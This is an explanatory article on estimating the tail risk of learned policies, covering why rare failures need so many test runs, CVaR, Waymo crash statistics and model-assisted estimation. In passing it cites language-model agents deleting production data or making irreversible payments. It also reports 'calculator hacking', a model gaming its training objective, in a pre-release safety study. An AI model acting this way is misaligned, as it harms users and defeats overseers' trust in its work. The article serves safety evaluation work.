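# Estimating the Tail Risk of Learned Policies: Why It Takes So Many Runs, and What Models Can Do About It

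## What is the tail risk of a learned policy?

A learned policy is a rule for turning observations into actions or outputs that a machine-learning system acquires from data or trial and error. A driving agent turns camera images and a route into steering and braking, and a language-model agent turns a request and the contents of a file system into text and tool calls. A policy's tail risk is the risk from its rarest and worst outcomes. A good policy may fail so rarely that an ordinary round of tests contains no serious failures, while its owner runs it so often that serious failures happen anyway. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a billion people run agents, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per run, such as deleting a production database or making an irreversible payment, can still occur many times.

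### Runs, returns and failures

A run (researchers also say "rollout" or "episode") is one trial of the policy, from a starting condition to an outcome. For the driving agent, it might be one trip with a given route, time of day and weather. For the language-model agent, it is one task, from the user's prompt to the last tool call.

When a run is scored, each step earns a reward and the return is the sum of these rewards, so a lower return means a worse run. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) study language-model workflows that answer a question about a financial report and then review the answer. The return in these workflows falls as the numerical error of the final answer grows.

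A failure is a yes-or-no property of a run, which somebody has to define beforehand. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, counted any collision with a wall as a failure of a simulated car. For a language-model agent, Yang and colleagues give the example of a combination of tool calls that deletes important data. Definitions like these don't distinguish near misses from safe runs, so a car that stops just short of the wall counts as a success, as does one that never came near it.

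Uesato and colleagues write the outcome of a run as c(X, Z), which equals 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. X is the starting condition, which the tester can choose. Z stands for everything else that varies, including the policy's own random choices, and the tester neither sets nor observes it. In normal use X follows some distribution of conditions: the trips people take, the prompts they type. The failure probability is

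p = E[c(X, Z)],

the average of c over both X and Z, or the share of runs that would fail if one could go on drawing conditions for ever. It is always a probability per run, so a rate per mile, a rate per trip and a rate per reply are different numbers even for the same policy.

### Quantile and CVaR

The failure probability doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Two other measures use the whole distribution of returns, and both depend on a small fraction alpha, say 10%. If the runs are sorted from worst to best, the alpha-quantile, called value-at-risk in finance, is the return 10% of the way up the list. The conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average return over that worst 10%.

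Bourigault and colleagues give a case small enough to work by hand:

| Return | Probability | Part inside the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0 |

Only 4% of the runs return 0, so the 10% mark falls among the runs that return 0.5, and the quantile is 0.5. The CVaR is (0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.5) / 0.10 = 0.3. It includes only some of the runs that return 0.5, because including all of them would cover the worst 12% of runs instead of the worst 10%. The mean return is 0.92, which doesn't show that one run in 25 returns 0.

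We can also compute the same number as CVaR = q − E[max(q − G, 0)] / alpha, where q is the quantile and G is the return. Here that gives 0.5 − 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.3. Once q is known, this formula lets us compute the tail average from an ordinary average of the shortfalls, max(q − G, 0).

If the worst outcome is −5 instead of 0, its probability is still 4% and the quantile is still 0.5, but the CVaR drops from 0.3 to −1.7. This sensitivity to severity is the main reason to prefer CVaR when some failures cause minor damage and others kill people.

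Alpha has to be chosen carefully, though. Bourigault and colleagues show that when all returns below the best possible one have a total probability less than alpha, CVaR equals (mean − (1 − alpha) × best return) / alpha, which is just the mean shifted and rescaled. For a policy that scores 1 on success and 0 on failure, this is 1 − p / alpha, where p is the probability of failure. If p is one in a million and alpha is 10%, CVaR is 0.99999. Measuring how severe the rare failures are requires an alpha about as small as p, and the estimate then depends on the same few runs as the estimate of p.

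### Unusual inputs and chance within a run

We write f(x) for the chance that a run from starting condition x fails, averaged over Z alone. Then p is the average of f(X), and very different policies can have the same p.

Two language-model agents can both have p equal to one in a million but fail in different ways. A brittle agent fails every time on one prompt in a million and never on any other. An erratic agent has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each prompt. Its failures come from sampling. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so an unlucky sequence of picks can cause a failure.

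A tester who repeatedly samples outputs from one ordinary prompt will estimate the erratic agent's risk correctly, given enough samples, but will estimate the brittle agent's risk as zero no matter how many samples they draw. If the tester instead varies the prompts and removes the randomness with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, the estimate will be correct for the brittle agent. But the erratic agent may show no failures, because greedy decoding never picks the improbable tokens that lead to them.

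Some research on language models measures the risk from random outputs, and some measures the risk from varying prompts. Yang and colleagues fix the prompt and estimate the probability of a rare event over the possible continuations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also concerns the probability of a harmful output for a given query, and it criticizes the usual safety evaluations for ignoring the randomness of outputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use greedy decoding throughout, so the response is a fixed function of the prompt and the only randomness is in which prompt comes up. Both quantities are legitimate, but a deployed agent faces varying prompts and random sampling together, so a low estimate of one doesn't rule out a high risk from the other.

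The driving agent faces the same two sources of risk. Low sun on a wet junction is an unusual input (X), while another driver's decision to run the red light is chance within the run (Z). Whether an event counts as X or Z depends on what the tester controls. The red-light runner belongs to Z on a public road but can be part of X in a simulator where the tester scripts the traffic. In the simulated driving task of Uesato and colleagues, X was the shape of the track.

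### The same policy under another distribution

Since p is an average over conditions, it depends on both the policy and the distribution of conditions. Suppose a language-model agent fails once in a thousand tasks that involve an old type of database and once in a million tasks otherwise. If one task in ten thousand involves the old database, p is about 1.1 in a million. If a new customer raises that share to 5%, p rises to about 51 in a million, roughly 46 times higher. The agent is the same, and the earlier estimate was correct for the earlier mix of tasks.

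Road data show how much conditions can vary. Waymo, the robotaxi company, publishes its crash rates beside human benchmarks. The human rate of crashes with a reported injury is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate across all its cities, to June 2026, is 0.67, and the rates for individual cities range from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The gap between those two cities is weak evidence of a real difference, because the Austin rate corresponds to only about eleven crashes. Some streets are harder than others, so the company reweights the human benchmarks towards the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmarks also leave out freeways, so the comparison is evidence only about surface streets.

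For language models, the conditions include more than the prompts. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. For "calculator hacking", their name for one way of gaming the training objective, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. They then split the forecast errors between two causes. Users of the new model bring different conversations, which is a shift in X, and the test environment differs from the real one, for instance in how tools respond, which is mostly a shift in Z. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real one perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off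 by a factor of about 2.5. Rates also drifted within a single deployment, often by more than they changed between releases, although updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) complicate that comparison.

Some researchers use a fixed, artificial distribution instead of trying to match deployment. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from random numbers by a set mathematical procedure, and they say that the resulting probabilities are reference measures, not estimates of how common a behaviour is in use. Such a distribution allows researchers to compare target language models on equal terms, but the comparison holds only for that distribution, because Eshra and colleagues' estimates vary substantially from one prompt distribution to another.

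### Finding a failure and estimating how often failures occur

*Failure search* means looking for a run that fails, and *risk estimation* means estimating p. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates these tasks and places a third between them, finding the most likely failure. It links estimating the probability of failure to acceptance and certification. For language models, failure search is usually called red teaming, in which people or programs look for prompts that cause bad behaviour.

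Searching for failures is useful because a single failure refutes the claim that a policy never fails and gives engineers something to repair. But a search is efficient because it concentrates on conditions where failure is likely, which makes it a poor measure of how often the policy fails. Uesato and colleagues observe that a searcher who knew f would do best to run the policy repeatedly from the single condition where f is highest. Those runs would reveal f at that condition and almost nothing about its average. Suppose the driving agent always crashes on a certain icy hairpin, which comes up once in ten million trips, and crashes on ordinary trips once in a hundred thousand. A good search finds the hairpin, but repairing that failure removes only about 1% of the risk.

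*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes a related problem with actual search methods, which tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored. An estimate of p has to include every way of failing, weighted by its probability. Estimating p can also take far more runs than finding one failure. Using the same learned failure predictor for both tasks, Uesato and colleagues needed a median of 5 runs to find a crash in simulated driving, but 750 runs to estimate the crash rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, the figures were 33 and 15,000.

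A collection of known failures is also a poor measure of how often failures occur. Williams and colleagues compared a sample of ordinary conversations with a set of prompts that had already caused misbehaviour in production. They looked at the kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases. Results on the ordinary conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the known-failure prompts, which is close to chance.

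A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Failures may be very rare, or the searcher may have looked in the wrong place. Unless the search samples from a known distribution, its result can't be used to set an upper limit on p.

### Bias, variance and relative error

An estimator is a rule for turning test results into a number. The simplest one here is plain Monte Carlo, which draws conditions from the stated distribution, runs the policy on them, and reports the share of runs that failed. We judge an estimator by the estimates it would give if we repeated the whole test campaign many times with fresh runs. Bias is the gap between the average of those estimates and the truth, and variance measures how widely they scatter around that average. The mean squared error, the average of the squared distance from the truth, is the variance plus the square of the bias.

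More runs reduce the variance of an estimate but not its bias. If the tyres in a driving simulator grip slightly too well, the simulated skid rate will be too low, and simulating another million trips will only estimate that wrong rate more precisely.

Plain Monte Carlo is unbiased, so its estimates average out to p over many campaigns, but the estimate from any single campaign can be far from p. Suppose p is one in a million and each campaign has a thousand runs. About 999 campaigns in a thousand will have no failures, giving an estimate of zero. The remaining one will have a single failure, giving an estimate of one in a thousand, which is a thousand times too high.

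A recipe that ignores the data and always reports zero has no variance and a bias of one in a million. Its mean squared error is a thousand times smaller than that of plain Monte Carlo with a thousand runs. Both recipes are useless despite their small typical absolute errors, 0.000001 for the constant zero and about 0.00003 for Monte Carlo. Their relative errors, meaning the error divided by the quantity being estimated, are 100% and roughly 3,200%.

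For this reason, researchers who study rare failures usually state accuracy as a ratio. Uesato and colleagues require the estimate to lie between p/ρ and pρ with a given probability, and use ρ = 3 in their main experiments. An estimate of zero can never meet this standard. Yang and colleagues count how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the truth in 95% of repeated trials. Williams and colleagues divide the larger of the forecast and realised rates by the smaller, after adding half a case to each count so that a zero does not make the ratio infinite. An estimate within a factor of three of the truth would still let a company tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. Direct testing takes so many runs because the estimate has to stay within such a factor as p shrinks.

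## Why does direct testing need so many runs?

With n runs, plain Monte Carlo estimates p as the number of failures divided by n. Each run is a yes-or-no trial with variance p(1 − p), so the estimate has variance p(1 − p)/n. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is the square root of that. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

sqrt((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / sqrt(np).

The product np is the number of failures we expect to see, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% requires 100 expected failures, which means a million runs if p is 0.0001. If engineers then make the policy ten times safer, measuring it equally well requires ten million runs.

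A standard error of 10% still leaves the estimate more than 10% off about one time in three. Other standards of accuracy need more failures or fewer:

| Aim | Expected failures, np | Runs if p = 0.0001 | Runs if p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing any failure | 3 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| Within a factor of three, 95% of the time | about 5 | 50,000 | 5 million |
| Relative standard error of 10% | 100 | 1 million | 100 million |
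| Within 10%, 95% of the time | 384 | 3.8 million | 384 million |

The factor-of-three row agrees with an experiment by Uesato and colleagues. Their simulated humanoid failed about once in 110,000 runs, and plain Monte Carlo needed 510,000 runs, or 4.6 expected failures, to meet the factor-of-three standard.

The last row relies on the bell-curve approximation. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) derives a number of runs that is always sufficient, (3/δ²) × ln(2/δ₀) / p, where δ is the relative error allowed and δ₀ is the chance of exceeding it. With δ = 10% and δ₀ = 5%, this is about 1,100/p, roughly three times the figure in the table. Both figures grow in proportion to 1/p.

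### What a clean record proves

Most tests of a good policy end with no failures. If the policy fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when np is ln 20, or about 3, so after n clean runs we can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 30,000 clean runs only show that p is below 0.0001.

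The 95% describes the test procedure. A policy with p above 3/n would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The 95% isn't the probability that this particular policy is below the limit, which would also depend on what we believed before testing. 3/n is an upper limit on p, not an estimate of it. A clean record of 30,000 runs barely helps us distinguish a policy with p of one in a hundred thousand, which would produce that record 74% of the time, from one with p of one in a million, which would produce it 97% of the time. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* raises the same objection to "we did not observe failures in this sample" as a safety argument.

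To show that N deployed runs will contain fewer than one failure on average, we must show that p is below 1/N. Under the rule, this takes 3N test runs without a failure, which is three times as many runs as the deployment itself.

The test is also hard to pass. A policy whose true p is 0.00005, half the limit of 0.0001, completes 30,000 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, its p must be about 58 times lower than the limit. If one failure occurs, the 95% limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing that p is below 0.0001 takes about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000. The longer test is valid if the team decides in advance to run it and allow one failure. Planning for 30,000 runs and extending the test after a failure gives the policy a second chance to pass, so a policy with p of exactly 0.0001 would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

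Ahn and colleagues also question whether 95% confidence is enough. A cautious regulator might assume the worst in the 5% of cases where the statement is wrong. That 5% would far outweigh a p of one in a million, so the test would establish very little. They suggest making the chance of error about as small as p. The number of runs grows only logarithmically as that chance shrinks, so an error chance of one in a million requires about 14/p runs, compared with 3/p under the rule of three.

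### When one failure outweighs millions of successes

Machine-learning researchers usually justify a test set with a guarantee for bounded averages. The standard one is Hoeffding's inequality. If every run scores within a range of width a, then

n ≥ a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs are enough to keep the true average from falling short of the measured one by more than ε, except with probability δ. For scores between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and a δ of 5%, this gives 150 runs. It doesn't mention p, so it can seem as if rare failures cost nothing extra.

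The number of runs needed, n, grows with the square of the score range, a. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that considers one at-fault crash bad enough to cancel the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. If each faultless mile scores 1 and a crash scores −100 million, the range is 100 million times wider, so the guarantee takes 10^16 times as many miles.

That number is higher than it needs to be, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that the range permits. If the car crashes once in 100 million miles, its true average score is about zero and the actual variance per mile is about 100 million, so a standard error of 0.1 takes 10 billion miles. A sharper inequality can't lower this figure, because it comes from how much the average actually varies.

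A tester can't rely on the data to show the problem, either. At that crash rate, a test of 10 million miles has a 90% chance of containing no crash. Every mile then scores 1, so the measured average is 1 when the true average is about zero. The standard error computed from the data is zero, so the estimate appears exact even though it is wrong.

If failures are scored as 1 and successes as 0, the range is small, but the permitted error ε has to shrink with p. If p is 0.0001 and ε is 10% of p, Hoeffding's bound gives 15 billion runs, thousands of times more than plain Monte Carlo needs.

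### The cost of estimating CVaR

CVaR has the same problem, with alpha taking over much of the role of p. Recall that CVaR = q − E[max(q − G, 0)] / alpha, where G is the return and q is the alpha-quantile. If we know q, estimating CVaR means averaging the n observed shortfalls max(q − G, 0) and dividing by alpha. Dividing a quantity by alpha divides its variance by alpha squared, so the variance of the estimate is

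Var(max(q − G, 0)) / (alpha² × n).

In practice we estimate q from the same runs. When n is large and the distribution of returns is smooth, this hardly changes the variance. If our q is too high by a small amount d, the first term of the formula rises by d. The average shortfall rises by alpha × d, which becomes d after we divide by alpha, so the two errors cancel.

The alpha² makes the cost look worse than it is, because most shortfalls are zero and their variance shrinks with alpha too. Let m and s² be the mean and variance of the shortfall among the worst alpha of runs. Then the variance of the estimate equals

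(s² + (1 − alpha) × m²) / (alpha × n).

So the effective sample size is alpha × n. With an alpha of 0.1% and 10,000 runs, we average about ten runs. The other 9,990 only help us find where the tail begins.

In the small example from the previous section, with returns of 0, 0.5 and 1 and an alpha of 10%, the variance of the CVaR estimate is 0.96/n. A thousand runs give a standard error of 0.031 on a CVaR of 0.3. The estimate of the ordinary mean has a variance of only 0.054/n, so CVaR needs 18 times as many runs for the same absolute error. CVaR is attractive because it is sensitive to how bad the worst returns are, but this sensitivity also increases the number of runs needed. If the worst return is −5 instead of 0, the variance rises to 116/n, and estimating CVaR to the same absolute error takes 121 times as many runs as before.

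The estimate is also biased, though the bias shrinks as runs accumulate. If n is smaller than 1/alpha, the estimated CVaR is the worst return observed. That is usually better than the true average of the worst alpha, so small tests tend to make the policy look safer than it is. Even with a large alpha, a test can miss a rare disaster that affects CVaR. Suppose one run in a million loses a million points. With an alpha of 1%, this lowers CVaR by about 100 points, but a test of 10,000 runs misses it 99% of the time.

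### Why learned policies are harder still

The formulas so far apply to any system with rare failures, including valves and aircraft engines. Some features of learned policies make direct testing even harder.

One reason is that the failure signal is yes-or-no, so it doesn't register near misses. If it did, one could try extrapolating the tail from successful runs. Uesato and colleagues left out several classical rare-event techniques because these use a score to move the tests step by step towards failure, and a yes-or-no signal gives no guidance until the first failure occurs.

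The runs also take a long time. To get reference values for 50 versions of their humanoid, Uesato and colleagues ran each version 160,000 times in a simulator, which took 231 days of processor time. Physical robots can only run in real time. For a language-model agent whose tasks take half an hour, 30,000 runs take 15,000 hours, and a person or program must also check each outcome. Counting the steps within a run as separate tests doesn't help much, because they share a starting condition, so a thousand runs of a thousand steps each still sample only a thousand starting conditions.

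After developers retrain the policy, the old runs are strictly evidence only about the old version. Applying them to the new version requires an argument that it is at least as safe. Among the 50 humanoid versions, which came from successive points in training, some later ones failed more often than earlier ones, so simply taking the last would have been a poor choice. Uesato and colleagues connect this with how rarely failures occur during training, which leaves the optimiser little to correct.

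Choosing between versions is harder than measuring one of them. When Uesato and colleagues compared the 50 humanoids by plain Monte Carlo, 36 had never failed by the end of the test, so the test couldn't rank those 36. But in the reference measurement, with 160,000 runs each, all but two of the 50 failed at least once. Even when failures do appear, small improvements take many runs to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting, with 95% confidence, that an update has reduced p from 0.0001 to 0.00008, we need about 2.8 million runs of each version.

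### How many miles would a driverless car need?

The classic calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers or safer. They treated each mile as a trial and used the American rates for 2013 as the benchmark: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

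| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

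The 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which here divides 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 8.8 billion miles is the distance in which we expect 96 deaths, enough to estimate the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, since 1.96/sqrt(96) is 20%. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the first distance and 400 years to cover the second. Detecting an improvement of 5% instead of 20% raises the last row's figure for deaths to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

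They regarded even these figures as optimistic, because the calculations treated the human death rate as fixed and exactly known. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and RAND later testified that it was 1.12 in 2015. Many injuries and minor crashes also go unreported.

Ten years later, Waymo's fleet has covered almost exactly the first distance. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. At the 2013 human rate, we would expect about three deaths over that distance. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately, and says it hasn't driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference in them, so we can't use the zero-failure calculation with its published rates to tell whether its death rate is lower than the human rate. The national benchmark would also be a poor match because it includes freeways, which Waymo's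 benchmarks exclude.

For less extreme outcomes the miles are sufficient. The counts below follow from the reductions that Waymo reports, and the last column is 1 divided by the square root of the observed count:

| Crashes | Expected at human rates | Observed | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 7% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 11% |
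| With a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 58% |
| Head-on, with an airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | 33% |

Three serious-injury crashes are far too few to measure the rate well. A 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over this distance, a factor of 14. But the whole interval is far below the human benchmark of 58 crashes, so there is little doubt that the rate is lower. So few crashes are enough to show this because the difference is large. For head-on crashes, both the difference and the counts are small, and Waymo doesn't report a significant difference.

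Waymo's results in two cities illustrate the rule of three. It had no serious-injury crashes in either Los Angeles or Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance in Los Angeles, so zero is strong evidence that Waymo's crash rate is lower there. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as the human benchmark would have none 15% of the time.

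These are the company's own figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has independently studied a smaller sample. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the institute examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. In Austin, it found a police-reportable crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but cautioned that the sample there was small.

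The 271 million miles also weren't driven by a single policy. Waymo pools miles across software and hardware releases because splitting them would reduce statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far. But the current release has driven only some of those miles, and the rest are evidence of its safety only to the extent that we believe it is no worse than earlier releases.

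### What no method can beat

When the record is clean, no analysis of the same runs can do better, whether it uses a simple formula or a neural network. Suppose one policy never fails and another fails with probability ε. If both complete n runs without a failure, their data are identical, so any method that approves the first must also approve the second. The second produces a clean record with probability (1 − ε)^n. A method that always approves a perfect policy, and wrongly approves the other at most 5% of the time, therefore needs about 3/ε runs, which the rule of three already achieves. Uesato and colleagues say informally that any approach based only on uninformed random sampling has this problem.

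A similar limit applies to estimating p. To be within 10% of the true value 95% of the time, we must be able to tell a policy with failure probability p from one with 1.22p, because the ranges of acceptable estimates for the two just touch. The average evidence one run gives for telling them apart is the relative entropy D, which here is about 0.0215p. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the two chances of mistaking one policy for the other after n runs must add up to at least half of e^(−nD). If each chance is to be 5% or less, n has to be at least about 75/p. Plain Monte Carlo needs 384/p, so no method can improve on it by more than a factor of about five, and the possible improvement is probably smaller because the inequality isn't tight. No unbiased estimator that uses only the outcomes can have a lower variance than plain Monte Carlo, which attains the Cramér–Rao lower bound of p(1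 − p)/n.

These limits assume that the tester draws conditions at random. Choosing them deliberately doesn't help much unless the tester knows something about where failures occur. Suppose the conditions fall into 10,000 equally likely groups, and the policy fails throughout one group and nowhere else, so that p is 0.0001. A tester who doesn't know which group fails, but never tests the same group twice, has a 95% chance of finding the failure within 9,500 runs, about a third of the 30,000 that random testing needs. A tester who could narrow the search to 100 groups would need only 95 runs, but would have to identify those groups without doing the runs that this saves.

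## How can a model save runs, and where does its error go?

A tester can get that knowledge from a model, meaning any approximation that helps to estimate risk. One example is a failure predictor, a learned function that gives the probability of failure from a starting condition, which the tester can use to find the groups worth testing. Simulators and curves fitted to the worst returns are models too. A language model under test is the policy, not a model in this sense. Running a model takes far fewer resources than real tests, but models are never exact, and the effect of their errors depends on how the tester uses the models.

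### Four uses of a model

The safest use of the model is to choose which real runs to make. In importance sampling, the tester draws conditions from a proposal distribution that makes those with a high predicted risk more common than in normal use, and runs the policy on them. The tester then multiplies each outcome by an importance weight, which is the condition's true probability divided by its probability under the proposal. Because every outcome comes from the real policy and the weights correct for the oversampling, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is badly wrong, as long as the proposal can produce every condition in which the policy might fail. The model's error increases the variance instead. Renganathan and Booth (2026) warn in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* that a poor proposal can give a higher variance than plain Monte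 Carlo.

The model can also replace the real runs. The tester runs the policy in a simulator, perhaps millions of times, and uses the simulated failure rate as a plug-in estimate of the real one. With so many runs, the sampling noise almost disappears, but any gap between the simulated rate and the real one becomes bias in the estimate. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compare fitting a model with importance sampling for a related problem, estimating a new policy's average return from data that another policy collected. The fitted model gives an estimate with low variance but a bias that is hard to quantify, while importance sampling has no bias but its variance can grow exponentially with the length of a run. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference,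 and optimization*, note a similar difficulty when engineers replace a slow simulation with a faster one, since the accuracy of the result is then typically unknown.

A few real runs can correct a simulator's estimate. The tester runs the policy from the same conditions in the simulator and in reality, then adds the average difference to the simulated rate. This removes the bias, as long as the real runs were not used to fit the model. The corrected estimate still has variance. According to *X4Val* (2026), a paper on evaluating policies with learned models, this variance depends on how much the difference varies from run to run.

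Finally, a model can extend the tail beyond the data, if each run has a score that shows how close it came to failure. Suppose a car's runs are scored for danger, and a score above 4 means a crash. In 10,000 runs, 100 score above 1, ten score above 2 and none scores above 4. An exponential curve through the first two points puts the crash probability at 0.00001, while a power law puts it at 0.0001. Some of the model's error is bias, because these data don't show which curve is right, and the wrong one can bias the estimate by up to a factor of ten. The model also adds variance, because each curve depends heavily on the ten runs above 2, which gives its estimate a relative standard error of 60% or more.

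### Bias squared plus variance

The mean squared error includes both kinds of error, so we can use it to compare these uses. To see why it splits into bias and variance, let P̂ be the estimate from one test campaign and m its average over many campaigns. The error of one campaign is

P̂ − p = (P̂ − m) + (m − p).

The first part is random and averages to zero, and the second is the bias, which is the same every time. When we square the sum and average it over campaigns, the cross term 2(P̂ − m)(m − p) vanishes because its random factor averages to zero. This leaves

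mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Dividing by p² gives the squared relative error, b² + variance/p², where b is the bias as a fraction of p.

### One policy, three estimates

Suppose that one start in a hundred is hard for the driving agent and leads to failure with probability 0.009. The other starts fail with probability 0.0000101. Then

p = 0.01 × 0.009 + 0.99 × 0.0000101 = 0.0001,

and 90% of the failures come from 1% of the starts.

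Plain Monte Carlo needs a million runs for a relative standard error of 10%. Only about 10,000 of those runs have a hard start, but they produce about 90 of the 100 expected failures.

Now suppose that a simulator misses half of the failures, so that its failure rate is 0.00005 when the true rate, p, is 0.0001. After 20,000 simulated runs, the sampling error is as large as the bias, and the root-mean-square error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 71% of p. A million runs reduce it to 50.5%, and ten million to 50.05%, but no number of runs will bring it below 50%. The 95% interval from ten million runs is narrow, about 0.000046 to 0.000054, but it excludes the true rate.

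In the third method the tester has a failure predictor that picks out the hard starts, and sends half of the real runs there. A hard start is now 50 times commoner than in normal use, so its outcome gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Outcomes from easy starts get 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted average is still right:

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.009 + 0.5 × 1.98 × 0.0000101 = 0.0001.

For the variance per run we square the weights:

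0.5 × 0.02² × 0.009 + 0.5 × 1.98² × 0.0000101 = 0.0000216,

less p², which is negligible. Plain Monte Carlo has a variance per run of 0.0001, so this method needs about 4.6 times fewer runs, or 216,000 instead of a million.

Most of the remaining variance comes from the easy starts. In 216,000 runs split evenly between hard and easy starts, we expect about 970 failures from hard starts but only one from an easy start, and that one gets 99 times the weight of each of the others. Sending only 23% of the runs to hard starts would require a sixth as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. Sending 99% there would require about ten times as many as plain Monte Carlo, because too few runs would go to easy starts. If the predictor picked its 1% of starts at random, an even split would require about twice as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. The estimate would still be unbiased in each of these cases.

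### How many real runs is a biased model worth?

The simulator in the example is wrong by half, but a small real test may do worse. With n real runs, plain Monte Carlo has a squared relative error of about 1/(np). A model with relative bias b and no sampling noise has a squared relative error of b². The two are equal when

n = 1/(p × b²).

By this break-even rule, when p = 0.0001, a model with b = 0.5 gives as accurate an estimate as 40,000 real runs, and one with b = 0.1 gives as accurate an estimate as a million. The expected number of failures in that many runs is 1/b² for any p, so the first model is as accurate as an estimate based on four observed failures, and the second is as accurate as one based on 100.

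The comparison depends on how well the tester would otherwise use the real runs. If they used half of them on hard starts, as in the example, about 8,600 runs would match the simulator that misses half of the failures.

Survey statisticians reason in the same way about biased samples. As *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) explains, a biased sample's "effective sample size" is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) checks two surveys against official vaccination records. The larger survey had a median weekly sample of about 25,000 people but an effective sample size of 2. The smaller, more carefully designed survey had about 2,700 people and an effective sample size of 9.

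*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models that simulate people's answers. Generating more answers reduces the simulation noise but doesn't bring the simulated answers closer to what people would say. The models it tested were worth far fewer respondents on middle-school mathematics questions than on social opinion questions, so a model's worth on one kind of question is a poor guide to its worth on another.

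The break-even rule is based on squared error, so it gives too little weight to underestimates. A simulator that never produces a failure gives an estimate of zero, which has a relative bias of only −1, so under this rule it is worth 1/p real runs, or 10,000 in the example. A simulator that triples the risk has a relative bias of 2 and is worth only 2,500. For a safety decision, the second simulator should probably rank higher, since an underestimate can put a dangerous policy on the road, while an overestimate usually wastes time and money.

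### Why the bias is hardest to check where the model helps most

Since p is in the denominator of the break-even rule, a model with a given relative bias is worth more real runs as failures become rarer. But checking that bias takes more real runs too. Consider a team that can afford 10,000 real runs and has a simulator that misses half of the failures:

| True p | Real runs the simulator is worth | Failures expected in 10,000 real runs | Failures expected if the simulator were right |
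|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 40,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.000001 | 4 million | 0.01 | 0.005 |

In the first row, the team doesn't need the simulator and can easily see that it is wrong. In the third row, the simulator is more accurate than the team's own test, with a relative error of 50% compared with 100% for the test. But the test will probably contain no failures or one, and neither result would be surprising whether the true rate is 0.0001 or 0.00005.

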